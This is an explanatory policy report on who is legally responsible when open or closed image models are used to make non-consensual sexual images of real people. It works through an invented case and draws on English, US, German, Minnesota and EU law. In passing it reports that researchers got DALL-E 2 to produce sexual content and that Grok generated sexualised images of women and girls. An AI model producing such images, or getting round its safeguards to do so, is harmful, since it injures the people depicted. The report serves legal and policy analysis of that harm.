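# Who is responsible when an open AI model is adapted to make sexual images of real people: developer, fine-tuner, deployer or user

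## Who is involved between a base model and an abusive image

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of an identifiable adult made or shared without that adult's consent. Faking such an image convincingly used to take time and skill with photo-editing software. Since 2022, generative image models, which produce pictures from a written description or another picture, have removed most of that work. A customer of a nudify service only has to upload an ordinary photograph of a person to receive a nude image of that person. Comparable images of children are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which the law treats separately and more severely.

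Several people and companies usually stand between the firm that built the model and the person who ends up with the image. Many of them never deal with one another, and each knows a different part of what happened. Lawmakers and scholars disagree about which of them should be responsible for the harm. An invented case makes the disagreement easier to follow.

### An invented case

A company, the developer, trains an image model on a very large collection of captioned pictures and publishes it for anyone to download. This is the base model, a general-purpose model that other people adapt. The developer chose the training pictures, decided whether to remove sexual ones, and wrote a licence that forbids sexual images of real people. It can see how often people download the model and, if it asked for contact details first, who they said they were.

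A hobbyist who has had no contact with the company downloads the model and saves photographs of Helen, an amateur climber who posts pictures of her routes on social media. He uses the photographs to train a LoRA adapter, a small add-on file that lets the base model produce pictures of her. This makes him the fine-tuner. He knows whose face he used and that she did not agree. He does not know what strangers will do with the file, though he could guess.

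He uploads the adapter to a model host, a platform such as Civitai or Hugging Face where people download models and adapters. His listing gives Helen's name, describes the file as a portrait tool and shows a few harmless sample images. The host can see the listing, the account behind it and the number of downloads, and it can delete the file. But it cannot easily tell what the adapter is for from the numbers inside the file, and deleting the file does not remove the copies people already have.

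The deployer is a second company, which runs an app. It keeps the base model on its own servers, puts a simple interface in front, charges per image and lets customers add adapters from the host. (The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" more widely, for anyone who uses an AI system professionally.) Every request, finished picture and payment passes through the company's servers, so it can see what people are doing better than anyone else can, and it could refuse any request. It may also be hard to find. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) described a network of over 400 apps and websites that passed as harmless tools and showed a deepfake interface only after installation. Researchers traced the network to developers in China and a company in Hong Kong.

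The last person in the chain is the user, a man who knows Helen from her climbing gym. He pays, picks the adapter, asks for a sexual picture of her and posts it in a group chat. Nobody else in the chain chose that picture. Helen learns of it when a friend forwards it to her. She has only the picture, and nothing visible in it shows which app, adapter or model was used.

Real cases often involve fewer parties. Many nudify services need one photograph and no adapter, and a user with some technical ability can run everything on his own computer, making him fine-tuner, deployer and user at once. Other cases involve more parties. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies behind such images into 11 categories, including search engines, app stores and payment processors.

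Helen is a realistic victim in that she is not a celebrity. In *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), Chi Cui, Yixin Wu and Yang Zhang studied a request board on the forum 4chan and found that 55.8% of the people targeted were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. That board may not be typical, and the earlier studies probably undercounted private individuals, whose images circulate less widely and attract less attention.

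### What is in the files

An image model is a long calculation, and its weights are the numbers the calculation uses. Training adjusts the weights until the model does a task well. For most image generators, the task is to remove random noise that the trainers have added to a picture, given the picture's caption. A model that does this well can start from pure noise and gradually turn it into a picture that fits a new caption. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets people download, run and change the weights.

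Fine-tuning means further training that changes what an existing model can or will produce. The simplest method changes all the weights and produces a second file as large as the first. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them, which takes less computation.

The saving comes from how LoRA builds the correction. Weights sit in large grids. Take one grid, W, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, so a million numbers. A full correction would need another million. LoRA multiplies two thin grids instead: B, with 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Together they hold 16,000 numbers, 1.6% of the million, but their product is again a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, which the software can add to the original:

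W′ = W + BA

Training changes only A and B, so the correction can shift that grid's output in at most eight independent directions. This would be a severe limit for training a new general-purpose model, but it is only a mild one for learning a single face.

A few photographs are enough partly because the base weights already cover skin, light, posture and clothing, so the adapter has to add only what distinguishes Helen from other people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that DreamBooth, a related technique released in September 2022, needed three to five pictures of a person. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports that adapters also need only a few images and consumer hardware, and that people share them separately from the base model. It cites a count of 35,000 model variants on public hosts that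 can produce non-consensual images of individuals.

The adapter can do nothing without a base model, and the base model cannot draw Helen without the adapter unless its training pictures happened to include plenty of her. Mai and colleagues describe investigators who seize a device on which no single file is a generator of abusive images, although the files together are. This complicates any attempt to blame one component for the picture.

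### What the developer can see

When the hobbyist runs the model on his own machine, the developer receives no requests to log or refuse. Mai and colleagues list the traces that remain: where a model is hosted, who downloads it, how people modify it, and what its outputs look like if someone shares them. Much of this information is self-reported and easy to falsify, and it disappears when files move to private forums or messaging channels. Requiring people to accept a usage policy before downloading creates a record of who took the model but does not constrain what they do next. Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms for open-weight models effectively unenforceable, citing the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion as their main example.

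A closed model stays on the company's servers, and people use it through a website or programming interface. The developer and deployer are often the same firm, which sees every request. When OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it kept the weights private, filtered sexual material out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and the names of celebrities, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got the model to produce some sexual content, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make intimate images of particular people.

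Closed models can also be used to make abusive images. In December 2025, users of X had Grok, the closed model of Elon Musk's company xAI, produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls, many of them in replies to posts. *From Celebrities to Anyone* cites an estimate of 3 million sexualised images made with Grok, 23,000 of them of children. Ding and colleagues also report abuse of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models. A company that can see every request can stop the abuse, but whether it does depends on what it decides to block and how well it blocks it.

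### How much of this there is

In *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, counted 181 websites that make nude images or videos from photographs of real people. Together they drew over 40 million unique visitors a month, and the busiest drew 9 million. Some charged as little as $1 an image. Only two checked that visitors were over 18. ISD looked only at the public web, between December 2025 and March 2026, and thinks the true scale is substantially larger. However, anyone who visited two of the sites was presumably counted twice in the visitor total.

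It is hard to say how fast the traffic is growing because the available figures measure different things. The analysis firm Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 services in September 2023. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* reports 20.7 million monthly visits, rather than unique visitors, to 31 sites in May 2025. A longer list of sites accounts for at least some of the apparent rise.

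Estimates of the money involved differ even more. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis and Lakatos, 2025) valued the business at up to $36 million a year. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (October 2026) listed 135 app-store apps able to nudify, with 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. Those totals include all of the apps' downloads and revenue, whatever people used the apps for, so they are weak evidence of how many people made an abusive image.

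The most quoted series of reports on AI and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) needs the most careful reading. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the number of AI-related reports to the tipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house, as 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, which concerned suspected abuse material it had detected in AI training data and contained no information police could act on. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that none of the 380,000 reports Amazon made in the first half of that year was of AI-generated material. The other 2025 reports include about 7,000 of users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM, 30,000 of users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt, and 145,000 of users engaging with or altering an abuse file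 without a prompt. In another 133,000, the role of AI was unclear.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery and has it removed, counts what its own analysts confirm, which makes its figures firmer. It identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* records 13 photorealistic AI videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of imagery they believed to be fake, up from 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 contained illegal material.

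These bodies count images of children, so their totals exclude adults like Helen. The totals also don't separate open-weight models from closed ones, the distinction that matters most for a developer's responsibility.

### The legal ideas

In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and the result is a fine or prison. In a civil case, Helen herself sues for money or for an order to stop, and she has to show only that her account is more likely true than not. The same act can lead to both kinds of case. In England and Wales it is a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, to share one, or to make a tool intended for producing them. US federal law, through the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, punishes distribution but not creation. Several US states do punish creation, though Ding and colleagues point out that their statutes leave it unclear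 who in the chain counts as the creator.

Most civil claims against the parties further back in the chain would rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Helen would first have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. Courts readily find that a driver owes this duty to a pedestrian, but they are much more reluctant to find that a company must protect one stranger from another.

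Helen must then prove causation, including that the harm would not have happened anyway, perhaps with a different model. The user's deliberate crime also traditionally breaks the link between somebody else's earlier carelessness and the harm, unless the risk of just such a crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator who left a client's house unlocked had to pay for what a thief took. But the decorator had a contract with the householder, and the developer has none with Helen.

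Product liability requires the maker or seller of a defective product to pay for the harm it causes, often without proof of carelessness. Lawyers dispute whether a downloadable file is a product, and whether a model is defective when it produces what its user asked for. The EU has settled part of this in its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

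When several defendants caused the same harm, many legal systems make them jointly and severally liable, which means Helen can collect the whole award from any one of them. That defendant can then recover a share from the others, known as contribution. If the app operator has vanished and the user has no money, this rule determines whether Helen or a solvent company bears the loss.

Intermediary immunity protects services that carry or host other people's content. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act bars most civil claims that treat a website as the publisher of its users' content, but it does not protect against federal criminal law. EU law protects a host unless it knows of illegal material and fails to act. Both rules date from a time when hosts held text, pictures and video. They are hard to apply to an adapter that can produce any number of new pictures of Helen, and harder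 still to apply to an app that generates the picture itself.

People who agree on all of this law still disagree about who should be punished in Helen's case, who should pay her, and how much anyone must prove about a picture that reached her with no record of how it was made.

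## The case for holding the user responsible

The simplest answer is that the man from the climbing gym is responsible. He picked Helen, knew she had not agreed, asked for a sexual picture and posted it. If he had asked the same app for a birthday card portrait instead, the sexual picture would not exist, even if the developer, fine-tuner and deployer had all acted exactly as they did.

People who hold this view often compare an image model to a camera or to Photoshop. Some customers use both to make abusive pictures, and the manufacturers know it, yet few people think this makes the manufacturers guilty. They hold that responsibility lies with whoever chose the harmful part. The user is also best placed to know whether the person in the picture consented, which separates a lawful picture from a criminal one. Sexual images of consenting adults are legal in most countries, and neither a developer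 nor an app can tell from a prompt whether someone consented. This argument about consent does not apply to CSAM, because children cannot consent. Rules that extend responsibility beyond the user also burden everyone who publishes a model, including researchers whose own users may never abuse anybody.

### Which acts are crimes

Much of the recent legislation fits this view, though England and the United States differ on which of the user's acts is the crime.

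Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 6 February 2026, makes it an offence in England and Wales to intentionally create a "purported intimate image", meaning one that looks like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state. The offence applies only if the person shown did not consent and the maker did not reasonably believe she did. Prosecutors need not prove that he meant to distress her or that anyone else saw the image, but he has a defence if he proves a reasonable excuse. The offence covers altering a photograph of a clothed person to make them look nude, but not cropping an existing nude photograph.

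Asking someone else for such an image is a separate offence, whether or not anyone makes it and wherever in the world the other person is. It covers requests addressed to nobody in particular, like those on the 4chan board described earlier. Parliament did not define "creating", but a customer who orders a picture from an app has probably created it in the ordinary sense of the word. If a court decided that the app's operator had made it, the customer might still be guilty of the request offence. Either offence carries up to six months in prison, an unlimited fine or both. Prosecutors must act within three years of the offence and within six months of having enough evidence. Sharing an intimate image, or threatening to, was already a crime, as the victims minister Davies-Jones (2026) noted in *Commencement of Offences Relating to the Creation of Deepfake Intimate Images*, a letter to a parliamentary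 committee.

In US federal law, the crime is publishing the image. The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly use an online service to publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without consent. A reasonable person must be unable to tell the fake from a real picture, and the prosecutor must show that the publisher intended harm or that publication caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor, and the court must order the offender to compensate the victim. The Act also requires platforms to remove such images on request.

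The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act's term for an online service covers most applications, so a messaging app probably qualifies. It is less clear whether posting to a group chat of a dozen people counts as publishing, because Congress did not define that word.

CSAM law has the widest coverage. English law forbids making, possessing or sharing a photorealistic image even if the child is imaginary, and a separate offence covers cartoons and drawings. American law is narrower because the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that purely synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict an identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 by prohibiting obscene depictions. The table, based on the comparison by Mai and colleagues, shows how the two systems treat AI-made images.

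| Act | Adult, England and Wales | Adult, US federal | Child, England and Wales | Child, US federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating | Crime | No offence | Crime | Crime |
| Possessing | No offence | No offence | Crime | Crime in some cases |
| Sharing | Crime | Crime | Crime | Crime |

The cases in the last column are images that show an identifiable real child, are indistinguishable from a real child, or are obscene. Under US federal law, Helen's acquaintance would have committed no offence if he had kept the picture on his phone, although some US states also punish creating or possessing images of adults.

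### Whether the provider shares the guilt

Even when an offence is aimed at the user, someone else may have helped him commit it. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for CSAM under German law. Two computer scientists wrote the scenarios, which two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed separately before resolving their differences.

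In the starting scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model that makes realistic images and uses it on his own machine to generate CSAM. The provider, meaning the person legally responsible for the model, used state-of-the-art safeguards during development. After release, the provider has no connection to the model and cannot see, store or share what users make with it. The terms of use do not mention CSAM. The team varied eleven properties of this scenario, including the model's purpose, whether somebody had modified it, whether people download it or use it as a service, the quality of the safeguards, and where the people involved are located.

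The user is the main offender in the starting scenario because he intentionally starts the generation. The provider can be an accessory only if it intentionally helps him commit the crime. German law has no offence of negligently producing child sexual abuse material, so a merely careless provider does not commit this kind of crime. Companies cannot be criminally liable under German law, so any charge would fall on the person legally responsible for the company rather than on the programmers under him.

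Intent is broader here than in everyday speech. It includes what German lawyers call conditional intent, where a person sees that a crime is a real possibility, accepts that it may happen, and goes ahead. Most of the eleven properties matter because they make this state of mind easier or harder to prove. Intent is easier to prove if the provider advertises nudity as a use of the model, and advertising CSAM as its purpose is enough to prove it. A provider that runs the model as a service has a chance to notice abuse and stop it, so it is harder for that provider to claim ignorance. A provider who knowingly lets users share the images through the service may be helping to distribute them, and one who knowingly sells them could be a main offender. If a third party modified the model, suspicion shifts mainly to that person, since the original developer is less directly connected to the user.

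Safeguards matter most, and the team thinks a charge of aiding is unlikely where they reduce the risk to a level the criminal law tolerates. Where they are missing or outdated, a prosecutor can argue that the provider consciously accepted the risk. The team also holds that safeguards must be state of the art when the user gets access, which for a downloadable model means the day of the download. This rule is demanding for open-weight developers, because a model published in 2022 and downloaded in 2026 would have to meet 2026 standards even if the file had not changed.

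Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that a clause forbidding CSAM in a model's terms of use gives the provider no protection in criminal law and may hurt the provider, because it can serve as evidence that the provider foresaw the abuse and accepted it. The clause is good evidence of foresight, since a provider must have thought of a use to forbid it. But conditional intent also requires acceptance, and a ban is weak evidence of that. The clause seems damaging mainly when the provider did nothing else to prevent the abuse, so that the ban looks like a formality. Removing the clause would not help much, because a prosecutor could still argue that anyone with the skill to build an image model knows about this kind of misuse.

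It is uncertain how far German judges would follow this reasoning. The team knew of no pending case against a provider of generative AI, and other experts might read the law differently. In the nearest precedent, from 1998, a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German business a suspended two-year sentence because the internet provider's customers had accessed CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the next year, but the law on providers' liability remained unsettled until 2007. In a University of Passau article (Haimerl, 2026), Steffen Herbold, who led the study, questioned whether restricting Grok's image tool to paying users was a sufficient response to the abuse on X. The study covers only CSAM, so it does not settle how German law would apply to a picture of an adult like Helen.

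### Who makes the output?

The comparison with cameras and Photoshop has fared badly in court. In two intellectual property cases in November 2025, an English judge and a German court each rejected an AI company's argument that its users were responsible for what its model produced.

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, partly because some generated pictures carried imitations of Getty's watermarks. The trade mark question was whether Stability itself had "used" those marks, which required active behaviour and some control. Stability argued that the model was a tool in the user's hands. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in a judgment published by the National Archives. She accepted the evidence of the computer scientist Hany Farid, who contrasted image models with Photoshop, where the user places every pixel. A Stable Diffusion user controls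 the request, but not the training data or the filters the developer added. Stability's barrister conceded that it was an overstatement to call the user completely in control. The judge applied this reasoning even to people who had downloaded certain versions and ran them on their own computers, although she accepted that Stability had less control there.

The judgment favours the developer much more where the user wants the offending content. Stability pointed out that Getty's own barrister had told the Court of Appeal that users who prompt for CSAM, rather than Stability, commit the offence. The judge agreed that this was true, though "not the full story". She saw an obvious difference, because a watermark can appear when nobody asked for it. Helen's acquaintance, by contrast, asked for the images he got. The law-firm comment in Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images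 v Stability AI* concludes that the court left room to hold users responsible when they deliberately seek infringing outputs.

The trade mark ruling was also narrow. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a law firm's summary, reports that the judge found infringement only for some early versions of the model and called her own findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". In a December 2025 High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she refused Stability permission to appeal against those findings but allowed Getty to appeal on copyright. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing the following year. That appeal concerns whether an AI model can be an "infringing copy", so the court is unlikely to decide who makes an output.

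The Munich court went further. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT reproduced lyrics by nine well-known German authors almost word for word. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect patterns learned from all their training data, and that the user who typed the prompt was responsible for the output. The court disagreed because, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and operated them, so the models significantly influenced the output. The judgment was not final, and the European Audiovisual Observatory thought an appeal very likely.

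The Munich reasoning points to the operator of a nudify service. The customer uploads a photograph and presses a button, which is about as simple as a prompt can be, and the operator's system generates the body. The English reasoning points to the customer, because the nude picture is exactly what he wanted. These conclusions are compatible, because the Munich judges asked whose choices shaped the content, whereas the English judgment's passage on CSAM is about who intended it. A user can have all the criminal intent while a company contributes most of the picture, and the company may then owe Helen compensation without being guilty of his crime. But neither case involved sexual images, and courts may not apply these copyright and trade mark tests to them.

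### When the user is out of reach

A more practical objection is that the user is often hard to hold responsible, partly because he may be anonymous. According to a Senate Commerce Committee summary of the TAKE IT DOWN bill, suing the individuals who publish intimate images is slow and expensive, and it is not always clear who published them. Identifying them is a problem of evidence, which a later section discusses.

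The user may also be a child. Hardly any of the nudify sites that ISD counted checked visitors' ages. Courts cannot convict a child under 10 in England or under 14 in Germany. Older teenagers can face charges, but many people would hesitate to give a 15-year-old a criminal record for using something a website offered him for a dollar. He is also unlikely to have any money, and parents in England are not automatically liable for their children's wrongs. An adult user may be no better able to pay, and a compensation order against someone without money is worth very little to the victim.

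Scale makes these problems worse because, if the estimate for Grok is even roughly right, police could investigate only a tiny fraction of the images its users made. The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law* (2026) called the English offence of creating such images long overdue but urged the government to go further.

Defenders of the user-centred view can reasonably reply that failing to find an offender does not make someone else guilty. When a hit-and-run driver escapes, the police do not charge the carmaker, and it would be unjust to do so merely because the company is easier to find. The victim still needs money, but it need not come from someone who is guilty. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates people injured by untraced drivers without deciding that any insurer did wrong. A similar fund could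 pay Helen.

The reply works only against people who would blame a company because the user can't be identified or punished. It does not excuse a company that has itself done wrong. In German law an accessory can be guilty even if the police never identify the main offender, or if the main offender is too young to punish, so long as the main offender intentionally committed the unlawful act. If a 13-year-old boy uses an app to make CSAM, and its operator knows this and lets him continue, a court can convict the operator even though it cannot convict the boy.

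## The case for holding fine-tuners and deployers responsible

People who want to hold fine-tuners and deployers responsible think the operator of a nudify service did something wrong before his first customer arrived. He took a general-purpose model, set it up to undress people in photographs, advertised it and set a price. Treating him as an accessory makes his guilt depend on somebody else's crime, but the app would have made similar pictures of other women for other men even if Helen's acquaintance had never found it.

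The main argument is that the operator of a nudify service chose to build a business on abuse, which is only one of a base model's many uses. The operator also earns money from every abusive picture and could refuse any request as it arrives. Closing the app stops all of its customers, at least until they find another, while convicting a customer stops only that person.

The case against the fine-tuner is harder to make. The hobbyist in the invented case picked Helen and knew she had not agreed, while the app's operator never picked her. But hobbyists often give their adapters away, so the point about profit may not apply to him, and if his file only makes ordinary portraits, he can say that somebody else chose to make the sexual images. Someone who trains an adapter to make a base model better at nudity has a different excuse, because he targeted nobody and some people will use his file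 to make lawful pictures.

Legislators in several places have recently written this position into law, but they disagree about what makes a tool unlawful. Some laws ban tools made for abuse. Minnesota bans tools that can produce a fake nude, whatever their maker intended. The EU also bans tools that lack reasonable safeguards.

### Bans on tools made for abuse

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as a generator of purported intimate images, the realistic fakes that it is also a crime for users to create. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offence can cover an adapter as well as an app. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, six times the maximum for the user.

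In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, the two ministers (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) explained to the House of Lords that, under the clause, prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would consider that the supplier made or supplied the thing for that use. They do not have to prove what he intended. The older offence of supplying articles for fraud, in the Fraud Act 2006, uses the same four verbs but requires proof that the supplier knew the article was designed for fraud or meant people to use it that way. Because the clause has no such requirement, an operator who labels his app a swimwear designer cannot escape liability by swearing that he believed the label.

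Consent matters only as part of a defence, in which the accused must prove that they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool to make images of anyone without consent. A service for adults who want nude pictures of themselves is therefore lawful only if its operator can prove they took these steps. The other defences cover crime prevention, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Academic research has no defence of its own, so a university team that built a nudifier to test detection software would have to argue that it was preventing crime.

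Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a stricter offence for tools that make CSAM, though ministers had not brought it into force by July 2026. It covers possessing, making or supplying such a tool, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. People accused of possessing or supplying a tool, but not those accused of making one, have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was.

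American laws of this type are narrower. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The word "sole" makes the ban easy for operators to avoid, because an app that also changes hairstyles arguably has a second purpose. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so Helen could not sue under it. Tennessee's HB 0769 makes it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create CSAM with AI, so it does not help adult victims.

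### Minnesota's ban on what a tool can do

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* (HF 1606) took effect on 1 August 2026. It bars anyone who owns or controls a website, program or service from letting users access, download or use it to "nudify" an image, and from nudifying an image for them. To nudify means to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part that an original picture of an identifiable person did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the person pictured. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes the law as a shift from prohibiting harmful conduct to targeting the technologies that make it possible.

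Under the statute, the operator's purpose is irrelevant, and so is whether anyone shares the picture. There is no exception for consent, so the definition covers a woman who uses an app to make a nude picture of herself as well as one whose neighbour makes it.

The main limit is an exemption for services that require technical skill, which the statute defines as "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment". The exemption is meant to cover Photoshop, because making a convincing nude by hand takes skill. This makes some sense as policy, because automation turned a rare form of abuse into a common one. But the exemption protects skilled abusers, and its scope will shrink as ordinary editing software automates more of the work. A photo editor could lose the exemption by adding one feature that does the work in a click.

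The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the money goes to services for crime victims. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times her actual losses, including mental anguish, as well as punitive damages and legal fees. Helen would have a strong claim if she lived in Minnesota, provided she could find the operator.

### The EU's safeguards test

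The EU has amended Article 5 of its AI Act, which lists prohibited uses of AI. The European Parliament approved the package of amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. The new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026. One covers realistic intimate material of an identifiable person made without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (European Union, *Prohibited AI Practices*), and another covers child sexual abuse material.

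Under the Act, a company that offers a nudify app under its own name is a "provider". The Act defines "deployer" broadly but excludes personal, non-professional use, so the man from the climbing gym is probably not a deployer, and his conduct is left to national criminal law.

According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the rule if it offers a system intended to make the forbidden material, or if that material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. Because the outcome must be reproducible, a one-off image is not enough. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) adds that, under the final text, the outcome must also be possible without significant technical modification of the system.

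Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when people try to get round them in foreseeable ways. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. What counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system, and the preamble gives open-source release as an example. A provider whose system is intended to make realistic nudes of real people must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate those people's consent.

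Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, whether or not the system had safeguards. A marketing firm that uses a poorly protected editor for holiday brochures does not break it.

The Commission published its guidelines on prohibited practices in February 2025, before the ban existed, so they do not explain what counts as a significant modification or an adequate filter. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The regulation leaves compensation for victims to national law.

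### Applying the laws to three tools

The differences are easiest to see by comparing the adapter that makes ordinary pictures of Helen, an app whose only real use is undressing people in photographs, and a general image editor whose filters often fail.

| Tool | England and Wales | Texas | Minnesota | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter for Helen's face, nothing sexual | Misses, unless the circumstances show a sexual purpose | Misses | Unclear | Probably misses |
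| Nudify app | Covers | Covers only if abuse is the sole intent | Covers | Covers |
| General editor with weak safeguards | Probably misses | Misses | Probably covers | Covers |

All of these laws except Texas's clearly cover the nudify app. The English wording also deals well with operators who hide what they sell, like those behind the 400 apps that showed their deepfake interface only after installation. Under it, a court can consider all the circumstances, including what customers find once they open the app.

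The hobbyist probably did not commit the English offence, because his listing describes a portrait tool and shows harmless samples, so a reasonable person would probably not conclude that he supplied it for making intimate images. The result would change if he had posted the same file in a forum where people swap sexual fakes, or had recommended an explicit base model to use with it. The evidence of purpose is mostly outside the file, although researchers have tried to measure from a model itself whether somebody has specialised it for abuse.

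In Minnesota, the adapter counts as software in the ordinary sense, but using it on one's own computer takes some technical ability, and a court would have to decide whether that ability is "substantial". Minnesota's definition also refers to an original picture that did not show the intimate part. An adapter trained on twenty photographs produces a new picture without altering any of them, so a defendant could argue that there was no original. Article 5 of the EU's Act applies to AI systems. The Act treats even a complete model as only a component of a system, so an adapter, which is a small correction to a model, is unlikely to count as a system.

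The hobbyist might still be liable under other laws. He processed Helen's photographs without her permission, which may breach data protection law. In England it is also a crime to assist an offence while believing that somebody will commit it, but he only guessed what strangers might do with the file, which falls short of belief. These laws are therefore easier to apply to the company that lets customers load the adapter into its app than to the hobbyist who chose Helen.

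The laws differ most on general-purpose image editors. Under a purpose test, the supplier of such an editor is normally not liable, even if he knows that its filters fail every day, because he did not make it for abuse. Minnesota's law has the opposite weakness, because it contains no defence for a company that tried hard to prevent abuse. If users in the state made a million attempts and the filters stopped 99.9% of them, the remaining 1,000 pictures could bring penalties of up to $500 million. The company could argue that it did not "allow" what it tried to block, which is a reasonable reading of the word, but no court has yet adopted it.

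The EU rule fits this case best because it requires adequate rather than perfect protection from a provider. But a small company cannot easily tell in advance whether its filters match the state of the art. A regulator would also need tests showing how often the system produces the forbidden images, whereas a single image might be enough in Minnesota.

### xAI's challenge to the Minnesota law

xAI, the company behind Grok, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, part of a website that tracks such lawsuits, lists two legal theories. One is that the law restricts speech because of its content, which American courts usually permit only for very strong reasons. The other is overbreadth, meaning that the law forbids a substantial amount of lawful speech along with the unlawful kind. According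 to Fortune (2026), xAI also objects that the definition of "intimate part" covers parts of the body that people routinely show in public. Minnesota took the definition from its sexual assault law, where it includes the groin and inner thigh.

The exemption for technical skill seems open to the objection that the law is too vague for people to tell what it forbids, since the exemption depends on how much skill is "substantial". The tracker's list of theories does not include vagueness.

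The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026) argues that the state's law regulates whether a tool may have a certain feature, which is conduct rather than speech, and compares this with a recent appeal ruling on computer code for 3D-printed guns. It says that any speech involved belongs to Grok's users, and that xAI has no right to sue on their behalf. It also argues that the law does not reach parody, because it covers only images that a reasonable person would take for real. Since xAI challenged the whole statute before anyone had enforced it, the memorandum says, the company must also show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. It points out that many of the images concerned are CSAM or obscene.

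That last argument is strong, but the memorandum overstates a precedent for it. It describes non-consensual sexual images as constitutionally unprotected and cites the Minnesota Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Casillas*, which upheld the state's older ban on sharing them. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the decision, in which the court expressly refused to create a new category of unprotected speech. The court upheld the ban because legislators had written it narrowly enough to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a law to use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest.

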